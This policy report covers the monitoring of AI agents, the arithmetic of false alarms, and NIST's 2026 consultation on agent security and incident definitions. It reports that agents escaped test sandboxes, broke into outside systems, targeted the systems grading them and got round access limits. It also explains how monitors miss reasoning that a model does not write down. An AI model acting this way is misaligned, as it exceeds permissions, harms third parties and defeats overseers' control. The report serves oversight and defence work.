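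Participants could not agree on who should monitor agents or who should act on the findings. In the invoice agent example, the model's maker might spot the same hidden sentence in fifty customers' invoices but doesn't know which bank account is correct, while the company using the agent knows the account but can't see the other customers' invoices. A law requiring only one of them to monitor would leave out information that only the other has.

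### The arithmetic of false alarms

Because harmful actions are rare, even a monitor that is nearly always right can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, a day's alarms take 84 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven people.

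In general, let *b* be the share of actions that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is then

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When harmful actions are very rare, reducing false alarms improves the share of alarms that are real much more than catching more harmful actions does. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will be right in only 0.9% of its alarms. Catching 99% of harmful actions would raise that share only to 1.0%, while wrongly flagging 0.01% of harmless actions instead of 0.1% would raise it to about 8%. For half the alarms to be real, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions could wrongly flag only nine harmless actions in a million.

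A second check on the alarms greatly reduces the number of false ones that reach staff. Suppose another model reviews each alarm, confirming 90% of the true ones and letting through 1% of the false ones. Staff would then see about eight true alarms and ten false ones a day, which they could check in an hour and a half. But the company would miss about two harmful actions a day instead of one, because the second model sometimes dismisses a true alarm and can't catch the action that the first monitor missed.

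This assumes that the second model doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, but two models with similar training may well flag the same harmless actions. The third row of the table assumes that the second model lets through 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught, out of ten | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
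| Second check, with independent mistakes | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Second check, with many shared mistakes | 8.1 | 200 | 4% |
| Two independent monitors on every action, either of which can raise an alarm | 9.9 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

A requirement that a monitor detect 90% of attacks is therefore of little use by itself, since a monitor that flagged every action would meet it. The requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, and the right limit depends on how many calls the agent makes. Over the invoice agent's 80,000 calls a year, the monitor in the first row would raise about 80 false alarms, or one every three working days, which an accounts department could handle.

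Monitors also do better when the harm takes many steps than when it takes a single call, as a fraudulent payment does. If a break-in requires 20 suspicious actions and the monitor has a 50% chance of catching each, it will almost certainly catch at least one, unless it can't detect that kind of activity at all.

### The agents that left their tests

The 2026 break-ins happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their models could hack. They took many steps, and most went unnoticed for a long time.

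OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the sequence of events. In late May, one of the company's teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, but the people leading the response didn't understand the significance of the messages. By July 11, agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and its investigators connected the two events the next day.

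OpenAI already had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, and it used them on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI reached this conclusion after studying the incident closely, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The same kind of retrospective review found that cheating had become more common during an earlier training run. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident.

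OpenAI now requires these monitors for all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule seems sensible, but it works only if severe alerts are rare, since a thousand a day would mean a new one about every minute and a half.

An agent may keep running for hours after a monitor flags it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to another OpenAI case, in which the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

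Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents that the company found by reviewing old records. Anthropic began the review on July 23, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. It searched 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

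In one of the incidents, an agent uploaded malicious software to a public registry run by an outside party. The registry's automatic security system removed the software after about an hour, but by then 15 real computers had downloaded and run it.

Nobody was watching when the agents reached real systems, whether the models or the test setup was more to blame. Anthropic mainly blames a mistake in setting up the tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which affects how much one should fear them. Irregular, which ran the tests with Anthropic, told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)).

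Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, that the first search missed. Staff discovered it in August while gathering records for an outside evaluator.

| Case | When agents broke into other systems | When the developer noticed | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By July 11 | July 19 | A security alert |
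| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | July 24 | A review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Gathering records for an outside evaluator |

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, a real example of a second check. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Reading them at five minutes each would have taken people nearly 400 working years, so Claude did the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence that Anthropic hadn't overlooked many cases of the same kind, but weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour, because the first stage skipped transcripts with no sign of internet access.

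Britain's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the institute's test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people or organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. OpenAI disclosed that the institute had also found two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol. These were hacking tests, and the Mythos 5 runs had the usual safeguards against hacking switched off, so the results can't be used to estimate how often an office agent would misbehave.

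The public learns about such cases mostly from the companies themselves. No US law requires OpenAI to disclose them, according to Fortune (2026), but the EU's AI Act gives providers of the most capable models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most serious ones. The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had reported a further case, involving a German wiki, but wouldn't say when it received the report. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer.

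### METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring

The outside evaluator in the fourth case was METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI models. Earlier in the year it had run a trial assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the results of which it published in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

In October, METR examined Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August. Part of the report assesses the risk that Anthropic's models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, partly because it monitors its own use of the models. Some of this monitoring is asynchronous, meaning that it examines records after an agent has acted, while other safeguards block actions beforehand. Anthropic thought its safeguards were "likely" to mitigate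 catastrophic harm from misalignment it knew about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model had a hidden flaw that affected its behaviour everywhere.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026)'s best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

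If METR is right, someone who read only the public version would have come away with too favourable a picture, which matters for any rule that lets a company vouch for its own monitoring. However, readers can't check the examples, and METR based its review entirely on Anthropic's internal report, without testing any monitors. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight.

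Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or remove parts of it, but did neither. METR made some minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all its conclusions. The *Risk Report* also discloses lapses. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists one in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

Testing the monitors directly would be more informative, and METR has tried this at OpenAI. *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations validate their monitors, and this result is a good reason to let outsiders do some of that work.

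Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on how well people oversee the company's agents. It also says that evaluators from several organisations will work inside the company to verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. If such evaluators had been in place in August, they could have tested the monitors that METR could only read about.

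### Monitors that look inside the model

OpenAI's claim that its monitors would have caught the July break-in depends on the agents having written down their plans. Newer models may write down less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An unchanged monitor that worked well on the summer's models could therefore miss more on their successors.

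Lindsey works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces its output. Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to explain completely how models work, but this proved difficult. In December 2026 the team announced that it was now concentrating on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Some of this research is on monitors that examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally between reading its input and writing its output.

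The team has had more success with tools that translate activations into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. That judgement comes from the people who build them, so it is fairly strong evidence against a requirement that relies on these monitors alone. They could still serve as a second check, because a monitor that reads activations may make different mistakes from one that reads text. The table of false alarms shows how much that helps.

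The accounts department probably couldn't run such a monitor itself, because a company that uses a model over the internet normally receives the model's text but not its activations. A law requiring this kind of monitoring would have to place the duty on the model's maker or whoever hosts it, though the department would still have to check the account numbers.

### What full logging costs

All these methods need records, and storing them is cheap compared with reading them. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, and each comes with 80 kilobytes of text, or about 20,000 tokens. A year's log would take up 29 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. A second model reading everything would process 20 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $20,000 a day, or about $7 million a year. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that some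 organisations avoid monitoring because of its cost. One paper in their review predicts a "monitorability tax", in which developers accept slightly less capable models or higher running costs to keep their agents easy to monitor.

The loss of privacy from logging is harder to measure in money. The invoice agent's full log would contain every email it opened, which might include an employee's sick note or a supplier's home address. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that the law may forbid a company to share such logs without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Removing names doesn't always protect privacy, since the times and details of an agent's actions can reveal whom it was working for. But if the company removes too much, an investigator may be unable to find the hidden line in the invoice.

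A complete log is also worth stealing, because it gathers bank details and correspondence that used to be spread over several systems. Someone hiding a fraud would have reason to alter it, and agents might interfere with logging systems too. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that in the July incidents, OpenAI's agents targeted automated systems that evaluated their performance, but did not affect the records those systems reviewed. Rein notes that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence, but argues that companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as any other critical security system.

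Logs help a victim only once someone reads them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm may own the records needed to establish what happened, and may have no reason to look at them until an outsider reports a problem. This was true of Anthropic's test records until OpenAI's disclosure.

Companies also have to decide how long to keep the records. Anthropic found its fourth incident about seven months after it happened. A company that deleted its logs after six months, the minimum that the AI Act sets for high-risk systems, might have had no record left of such an incident. A company could keep the list of tool calls for several years and delete the full text sooner, which would protect employees' privacy and leave less data to steal. But someone investigating an old case could then no longer tell an injection from the agent's own mistake.

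## How public consultation has shaped the requirements

NIST had heard about some of these monitoring problems before the summer's break-ins. Respondents to its January 2026 request for comment said that logging standards for agents were immature, and that the official definition of an incident did not fit an agent that does harm without being attacked. In October, NIST and two other agencies published a new definition. It is unclear how much the comments influenced it, because the White House had told NIST to work on AI incidents before the request went out.

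### The questions

NIST published the request on January 8 and accepted comments for 60 days, until March 9. It contains 24 questions on five subjects. The first four are threats to agents, security practices, ways to assess an agent's security, and ways to limit and monitor the environments where agents act. The fifth covers policy, research and what other countries are doing. NIST marked nine questions as priorities for respondents who were short of time. None came from the fifth subject, so respondents who answered only the priority questions were not asked what the government should do.

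Two of the priority questions dealt with monitoring. In one, NIST asked how to detect security incidents after an agent is deployed. In the other, it asked how to monitor an agent's environment, what obstacles there are to using traditional methods, and whether there are legal or privacy difficulties. For the invoice agent, the environment would be the mailbox, the supplier records and the bank. NIST also asked how much progress companies had made in undoing an agent's unwanted actions.

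The request's wording discouraged comments on binding rules. The word "mandatory" appears in only one question, about whether mandatory or public disclosures could create new vulnerabilities. NIST had also announced in January that the answers would inform "voluntary guidelines and best practices", so it had settled on voluntary guidance before receiving any comments.

NIST promised to post every relevant comment without redaction and warned respondents to leave out confidential business information. This lets anyone check what a company told the government. But a company that had lost money through its agent had good reason to say nothing, because reporting the loss would have meant describing the weakness publicly.

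### Who answered

Published counts of the comments NIST received range from 932 to the "over 80 substantive comments" counted by Wallsten and Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Both may be right, since the larger number probably covers every submission, including duplicates and one-line remarks, and the smaller one only the filings that dealt with NIST's questions at some length. The document numbers in their list go up to 535, which suggests that NIST posted several hundred comments they left out.

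They link to about 70 filings. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic responded, along with banks, defence contractors, about a dozen trade associations and many companies that sell security or identity products. Hugging Face also responded, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The California Privacy Protection Agency is the only regulator on the list.

Because the list is a selection, it is harder to establish who didn't respond. Meta and xAI aren't on it, and neither is any consumer group or trade union. But it also omits the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and the think tank CNAS, both of which responded. The Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers, is missing too, as are two industry coalitions whose joint comments the Center for Cybersecurity Policy published.

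Businesses that only use agents seem to have had few representatives apart from the banks. Their interests differ from the sellers'. For example, the company with the invoice agent would probably like the seller to bear the loss when the agent pays a fraudster, but sellers had no reason to suggest that to NIST.

Some of the best-informed respondents skipped the monitoring questions. Anthropic answered 11 questions but skipped the one about monitoring an agent's environment and all those on assessment, including how to detect incidents. It did recommend, under another heading, that the scaffold keep records that let a reviewer or automated monitor work out what an agent did and why. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam's index, Google dealt mainly with threats and security practices, while OpenAI answered both monitoring questions.

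Anthropic also told NIST that the attacks it described came from its own research "rather than observed incidents". The break-in by one of its own agents that January doesn't contradict this statement, which was about attacks on agents. But Anthropic did not discover the break-in until August, after disclosing three later incidents in July. In March, no consultation could have collected some of the most useful evidence about monitoring, because it was in test logs that nobody had read.

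### What respondents asked for

In May 2026 NIST published AI 800-5, its own summary of the responses, in which Riggs and colleagues found wide agreement that agents bring new kinds of threat and that security worries are holding back adoption. The second finding deserves some caution, because NIST had asked directly how far security threats were a barrier to adoption, and many respondents sell either agents or products to protect them. NIST had offered help, and the commenters wanted government to provide it by giving guidance on implementation, helping companies share information and promoting standards.

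According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, respondents most often wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a separate one for agents. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) all took this view. This approach is practical because a company that already applies SP 800-53 to its payment software could add a few controls for the agent, and its auditors would know most of the material. Under a separate framework, the company might have to document the same password rules twice. CNAS similarly pointed out that monitoring and access control are old concerns in software, though it thought agents also raise new ones.

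An extended framework keeps the assumptions of the original. If the original covers only harm caused by attackers, an extension for agents may list more kinds of attacker but still leave out the agent's own mistakes, such as paying a bill twice.

Partnership on AI, Splunk and CSET all reported that standards for logging agents' behaviour are underdeveloped. Splunk sells software for analysing logs and would gain from such standards, but CSET and Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many technology companies among its members, have less to gain. Without a standard, one vendor might log the full text of each invoice and another only its file name, so a company that changed vendors could not compare this year's failures with last year's.

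Several companies wanted the amount of human oversight to depend on what is at stake. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without anyone checking. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for a public database of AI vulnerabilities, similar to the CVE list of known flaws in ordinary software.

The table compares five of these requests with what was already under way before the comments closed and what has happened since.

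| Request | Who made it | Already under way | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend existing frameworks to agents | Amazon, Microsoft, CSET and many others | NIST opened its overlay project in August 2025 | No agent overlay yet |
| Better logging standards | Partnership on AI, Splunk, CSET | SP 800-53 has a general logging control | Advice to keep evidence, but no common format for agents' logs |
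| Identities for agents | Okta, GoDaddy, Twilio and others | NIST published its concept paper in February 2026 | Design principles published in October |
| A public database of AI vulnerabilities | Lockheed Martin, AI Policy Network | CVE covers ordinary software | Information sharing is on NIST's list of future work |
| New incident definitions | Anthropic, Microsoft | The White House had told NIST to work on AI incident response | New definition published in October |

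NIST started the overlays and the identity project before it received the comments, so the comments could hardly have prompted them. They may have confirmed that these projects were worth continuing, or changed their details. Incident definitions are the best place to look for a stronger effect, because readers can compare NIST's older definition with the new one word by word.

### A definition for harm without an attacker

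Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that its definition of a cybersecurity incident doesn't suit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The definition comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, and NIST uses it in SP 800-61, its guide to incident response. Anthropic focused on the conditions that the event must happen "without lawful authority" and must endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system.

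Anthropic gave three examples that it thought failed these tests. In the first, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. In the second, the agent without email passes on a message through a calendar invitation. In the third, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information. In each case the agent has permission for every step, and no attacker is involved.

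Anthropic traced the same gap through NIST's other publications.

| NIST document | Subject | What it leaves out, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-61 | Incident response | Harm with no attacker, since all seven of its examples begin with one |
| AI 100-2 | Attacks on AI systems | Failures that come from design flaws |
| AI 800-1 | Deliberate misuse of models | Accidental harm to the public |
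| AI 600-1 | Risks of generative AI | Misaligned goals, which were in the April 2024 draft but not the final version |
| SP 800-218A | Secure development of AI models | Deployment and operation |

The change to AI 600-1 is telling because NIST had included the risk in a draft and then removed it. Still, Anthropic overstates its case. NIST's January request had already named specification gaming by uncompromised models as one of its three main concerns, so the agency already knew about the risk.

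Anthropic also left out half of the definition. As quoted by NIST, NSA and CISA, the definition includes events that break, or are about to break, the law or an organisation's rules on security and acceptable use. This half has no condition about lawful authority. If company policy forbids an agent to learn salaries, the old definition applies when the agent works them out. The mistaken deletion is a better example for Anthropic, because few companies have a policy against misreading an instruction.

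### The workshop in May

On May 14, 2026, two months after the comments closed, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents, partly to explore definitions. In the opening session, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of incident in *AI Incident Management*. The first was attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection and data poisoning. The second was incidents in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction caused harm. Their examples of malfunction included specification gaming.

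Under the second definition, the invoice agent's double payment would count as an incident because it was a malfunction and the company lost money. But Raunak and Cihon suggested that NIST might limit the harms to those affecting national security and public safety, which would exclude the payment again.

Many of the organisations that had filed comments also took part in the workshop. Speakers came from Amazon's cloud business, Google, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum. Partnership on AI and Hugging Face were on a panel about who is responsible for responding to incidents involving agents. An organisation with enough staff could therefore make its case in writing in March and in person in May. The written comments don't include anything it added in person.

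NIST published its report on the workshop, IR 8621, on November 2, more than two weeks after the new definition came out. The published report can't have influenced the definition, though the officials who wrote the definition could have known what participants said in May. The NIST bulletin announcing the report describes it as covering harm from misuse, malfunction and "unintended actions". The May slides had headings for only the first two.

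### Comparing the definitions

The October definition of a control incident covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise a limit set by the operator. The table shows how Anthropic's examples would likely be classified under this definition, the old definition and the working definition from May. None of the agencies has ruled on these cases.

| Example | Old definition | May 2026, AI-induced incident | October 2026, control incident |
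|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes too many emails | Doubtful, since the agent had authority to delete | Yes, if the loss did harm | Doubtful, since the user did ask for deletions |
| Sends a message through a calendar invitation | Only if it broke a company policy | Only if it did harm | Probably, if significant, because it got round a limit |
| Works out salaries from permitted documents | Only if it broke a company policy | Only if it did harm | Probably, if significant, because the limit was meant to keep salaries from it |

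Anthropic got part of what it asked for. The October definition covers an uncompromised agent that gets round a restriction, even an implied one. It doesn't clearly cover an agent that misunderstands an instruction and does damage without breaking any limit, which was Anthropic's first example. The May definition would have been better for that case, but the October definition lets an organisation report an incident before anybody has been hurt.

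### Cause or sequence

The wording of the October document suggests that the comments influenced the definition. In a footnote, the agencies quote the definition that Anthropic had criticised and explain how a control incident differs. They add that such an incident may have nothing to do with computer security, and their examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders and "unauthorized financial transactions". This explanation seems to respond to Anthropic's complaint that the old definition was about data and not about actions in the world.

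The other reason is that at least one person who knew the comments well also worked on the definitions. Peter Cihon was the named contact for the January request and co-wrote NIST's summary of the responses with four others. Two months later, in May, he presented the working definitions.

There are also explanations for IR 8621 other than public consultation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, six months before the request, the White House told NIST to work with industry to include AI in standards and best practices for incident response. NIST gives this directive as the reason for IR 8621, and Raunak and Cihon's slides also begin with it.

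NIST's January request was mostly about agents in ordinary use. The break-ins followed that summer, carried out by agents that had escaped from the sandboxes in which developers test their models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the October document as the government's most detailed security guidance on these sandboxes. The break-ins therefore influenced the document's focus on training and evaluation more than the comments did.

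Similar advice also came from several sources. Simmons (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* that security experts responded to Anthropic's July disclosure of the first three incidents by calling for stronger operational controls. Many respondents had asked for much the same in March. When a recommendation appears in public comments, a workshop and the trade press, readers can't tell from the final document where the agencies got it.

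The record therefore shows the order of events but doesn't prove what caused the changes. Most likely, the Action Plan put incidents on NIST's agenda, the comments and the workshop helped with the wording, and the break-ins determined the timing and the focus on testing. NIST could settle the question by publishing a list of the main comments and what it did about each, but it isn't required to.

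### Voluntary guidance or legal duties

Nine groups in Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary asked for voluntary, risk-based guidance that is not too prescriptive. Most are trade associations, including BSA, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association. The Frontier Model Forum began its response by thanking NIST for developing voluntary guidelines. The Consumer Technology Association put the economic benefit at $450 billion to $650 billion in annual revenue by 2030, but that figure does not estimate how much of the revenue a security rule would cost.

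Anthropic gave a better argument, which was that agents differ so much, and change so fast, that a required design would be too narrow for most of them or too vague to be useful. Experience supports this, since a law passed in early 2025 might well have required filters for malicious text, forcing companies to buy a defence that adaptive attacks usually get past.

Wallsten and Oh Lam report no filing that called for legal duties, but this is weak evidence of how many people want them. NIST can't impose duties on private companies and had announced that its guidance would be voluntary, so supporters of binding rules had little reason to argue for them in this consultation. The Computing Community Consortium went a little way toward such rules by urging NIST to create incentives for companies to design security in from the start. The Future of Life Institute argued that the public and businesses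 would adopt agents more readily once developers had dealt with the deeper security problems. That argument answers the claim that security slows adoption, but it doesn't settle who should require security.

Anthropic's own filing contains material for a stronger case for legally requiring developers to be open about their agents. Anthropic told NIST that the market for agents' tools "rewards shipping fast and connecting broadly", and that nobody has agreed what counts as secure enough. It also described how voluntary labelling can fail. If some developers label their agents so that websites can recognise them, and websites respond by blocking or charging those agents, the developers lose business to competitors who hide theirs. Anthropic used this example to argue for standards that reward openness, but it is also a standard argument for a legal duty, since a developer loses less by being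 honest when its competitors have to be honest too. The duty would be hard to enforce against foreign developers, as Anthropic's comments about foreign competition imply.

Customers' buying decisions also can't protect everyone. Anthropic expects large companies to demand good security before they let agents handle sensitive work, and they probably will. But Hugging Face was not a customer of the tests that led to the break-in it suffered, so it had no contract in which to demand security.

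Anthropic suggested that government might, "where appropriate", write expectations about measurement into regulatory frameworks. The distinction between measuring security and prescribing a design seems sound, because a duty to log every tool call or report a break-in would be much less likely to go out of date than a duty to install a certain kind of filter.

### How voluntary standards acquire force

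Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that the choice between voluntary and binding frameworks matters as much as the trade associations think. They argue that "voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect", because other institutions adopt them. They name three ways this happens, each of which could affect the seller of the invoice agent.

Government procurement is one way NIST's voluntary guidance can become mandatory. A federal department that wants an AI agent to handle invoices can write the guidance into the contract, and a seller that ignores it loses the sale. The Department of Defense already requires many contractors to follow SP 800-171, NIST's guidelines on protecting sensitive government information.

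The second is insurance. An insurer deciding what to charge the seller needs a list of questions and can take one from a NIST document. The seller can still answer that it doesn't check new account numbers, but it may then pay more or get no cover.

The third is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose a customer loses $4,200 to the fraudster and sues the seller, and NIST's guidance by then recommends that a person approve any first payment to a new account. The guidance wouldn't decide the case, but the seller would have to explain why its agent had no such step. Following a standard can also protect a company. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business that reasonably conforms to certain recognised security frameworks, including NIST's, has a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches.

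Wallsten and Oh Lam give no examples of their own. Procurement has the clearest precedent of the three routes. The negligence route is still a prediction for agents, and courts may take years to test it. Bank supervision under the OCC framework could be a fourth route.

If this argument is right, a trade association that successfully argues for voluntary guidance gains less than it hoped, because its members avoid fines but may still have to follow the guidance to get contracts and insurance.

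### Small developers and competition

The App Association, which represents small software developers, also wants voluntary guidance. It warned NIST not to assume that every company has the resources of the largest cloud providers, because guidance written for those providers could shut small developers out. For example, if following a standard cost $200,000 regardless of company size, a start-up with 40 customers for its invoice agent would have to recover $5,000 from each, while a rival with 4,000 customers would need $50 from each.

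According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, no other respondent raised this directly. Anthropic did raise the related concern that a few gatekeepers could come to control the connections between agents and websites and charge for access without adding value.

Wallsten and Oh Lam don't think any one company can write the rules for its own benefit. The respondents work on many parts of an agent, from models to sandboxes, and no part is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to define the whole framework. They are more concerned about what happens once NIST picks a design, and agent identity is their main example. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming system for agents based on domain names. Okta, which sells identity software, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". If NIST built its guidance around one company's approach, every other company would have to make its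 products fit that approach, and the chosen company would keep an advantage for years.

This concern seems better founded than the general one, because a fragmented market offers little protection once there is a single default. NIST could reduce the danger by specifying what an identity must prove, such as which department an agent works for, and letting companies compete over how to prove it. This would also help the App Association's members, who could choose a cheap method.

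### Consultations in Europe and Singapore

The consultation procedure matters more when guidance is later enforced. When a US agency issues a binding rule after public comment, courts generally expect it to respond to significant objections. That duty doesn't apply to requests for information or voluntary guidelines. NIST promised to consider every relevant comment but didn't commit to answering any. An insurer could therefore hold a company to guidance even though the agency that issued it never had to respond to the company's objections.

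A few months before NIST consulted on a similar subject, the European Commission collected views on draft guidance for reporting serious incidents under the AI Act, from September 26 to November 7, 2025. From October 22 to December 31, 2025, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency consulted on its draft addendum about agents.

| | NIST, on agent security | European Commission, on serious incidents | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, on securing agents |
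|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 60 days | 6 weeks | 10 weeks |
| What people commented on | A list of questions | Draft guidance and a draft reporting form | Draft guidance |
| Who could take part | Anyone | Anyone with an interest | Anyone with an interest |
| What the public gets to read | Every relevant comment, in full, and NIST's summary | Normally a summary of the results | Usually the final text, sometimes with a note on the feedback |
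| Duty to answer comments | None | No duty to answer each one, but the Commission's own guidelines call for an account of the results | No general legal duty |
| Force of the final document | Voluntary | Explains a binding law | Voluntary |

None of the three had to reply to an individual company. The Commission's consultation had the most at stake, because its guidance will affect how authorities apply a law that carries fines. For instance, the guidance could help the provider of a recruitment agent decide which failures it must report.

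NIST was the most open about the comments it received. Readers can compare Anthropic's filing, for example, with the October definition. But NIST began with questions, so there is no earlier draft to show what the comments changed. The EU and Singapore began with drafts, so readers can compare these with the final versions, but may not be able to find out who asked for a particular change.

NIST is now also consulting on drafts of its attack taxonomy and its new risk management framework. Respondents can therefore propose exact wording for either document, for example to cover an agent that pays the same bill twice, and later check whether NIST used it.
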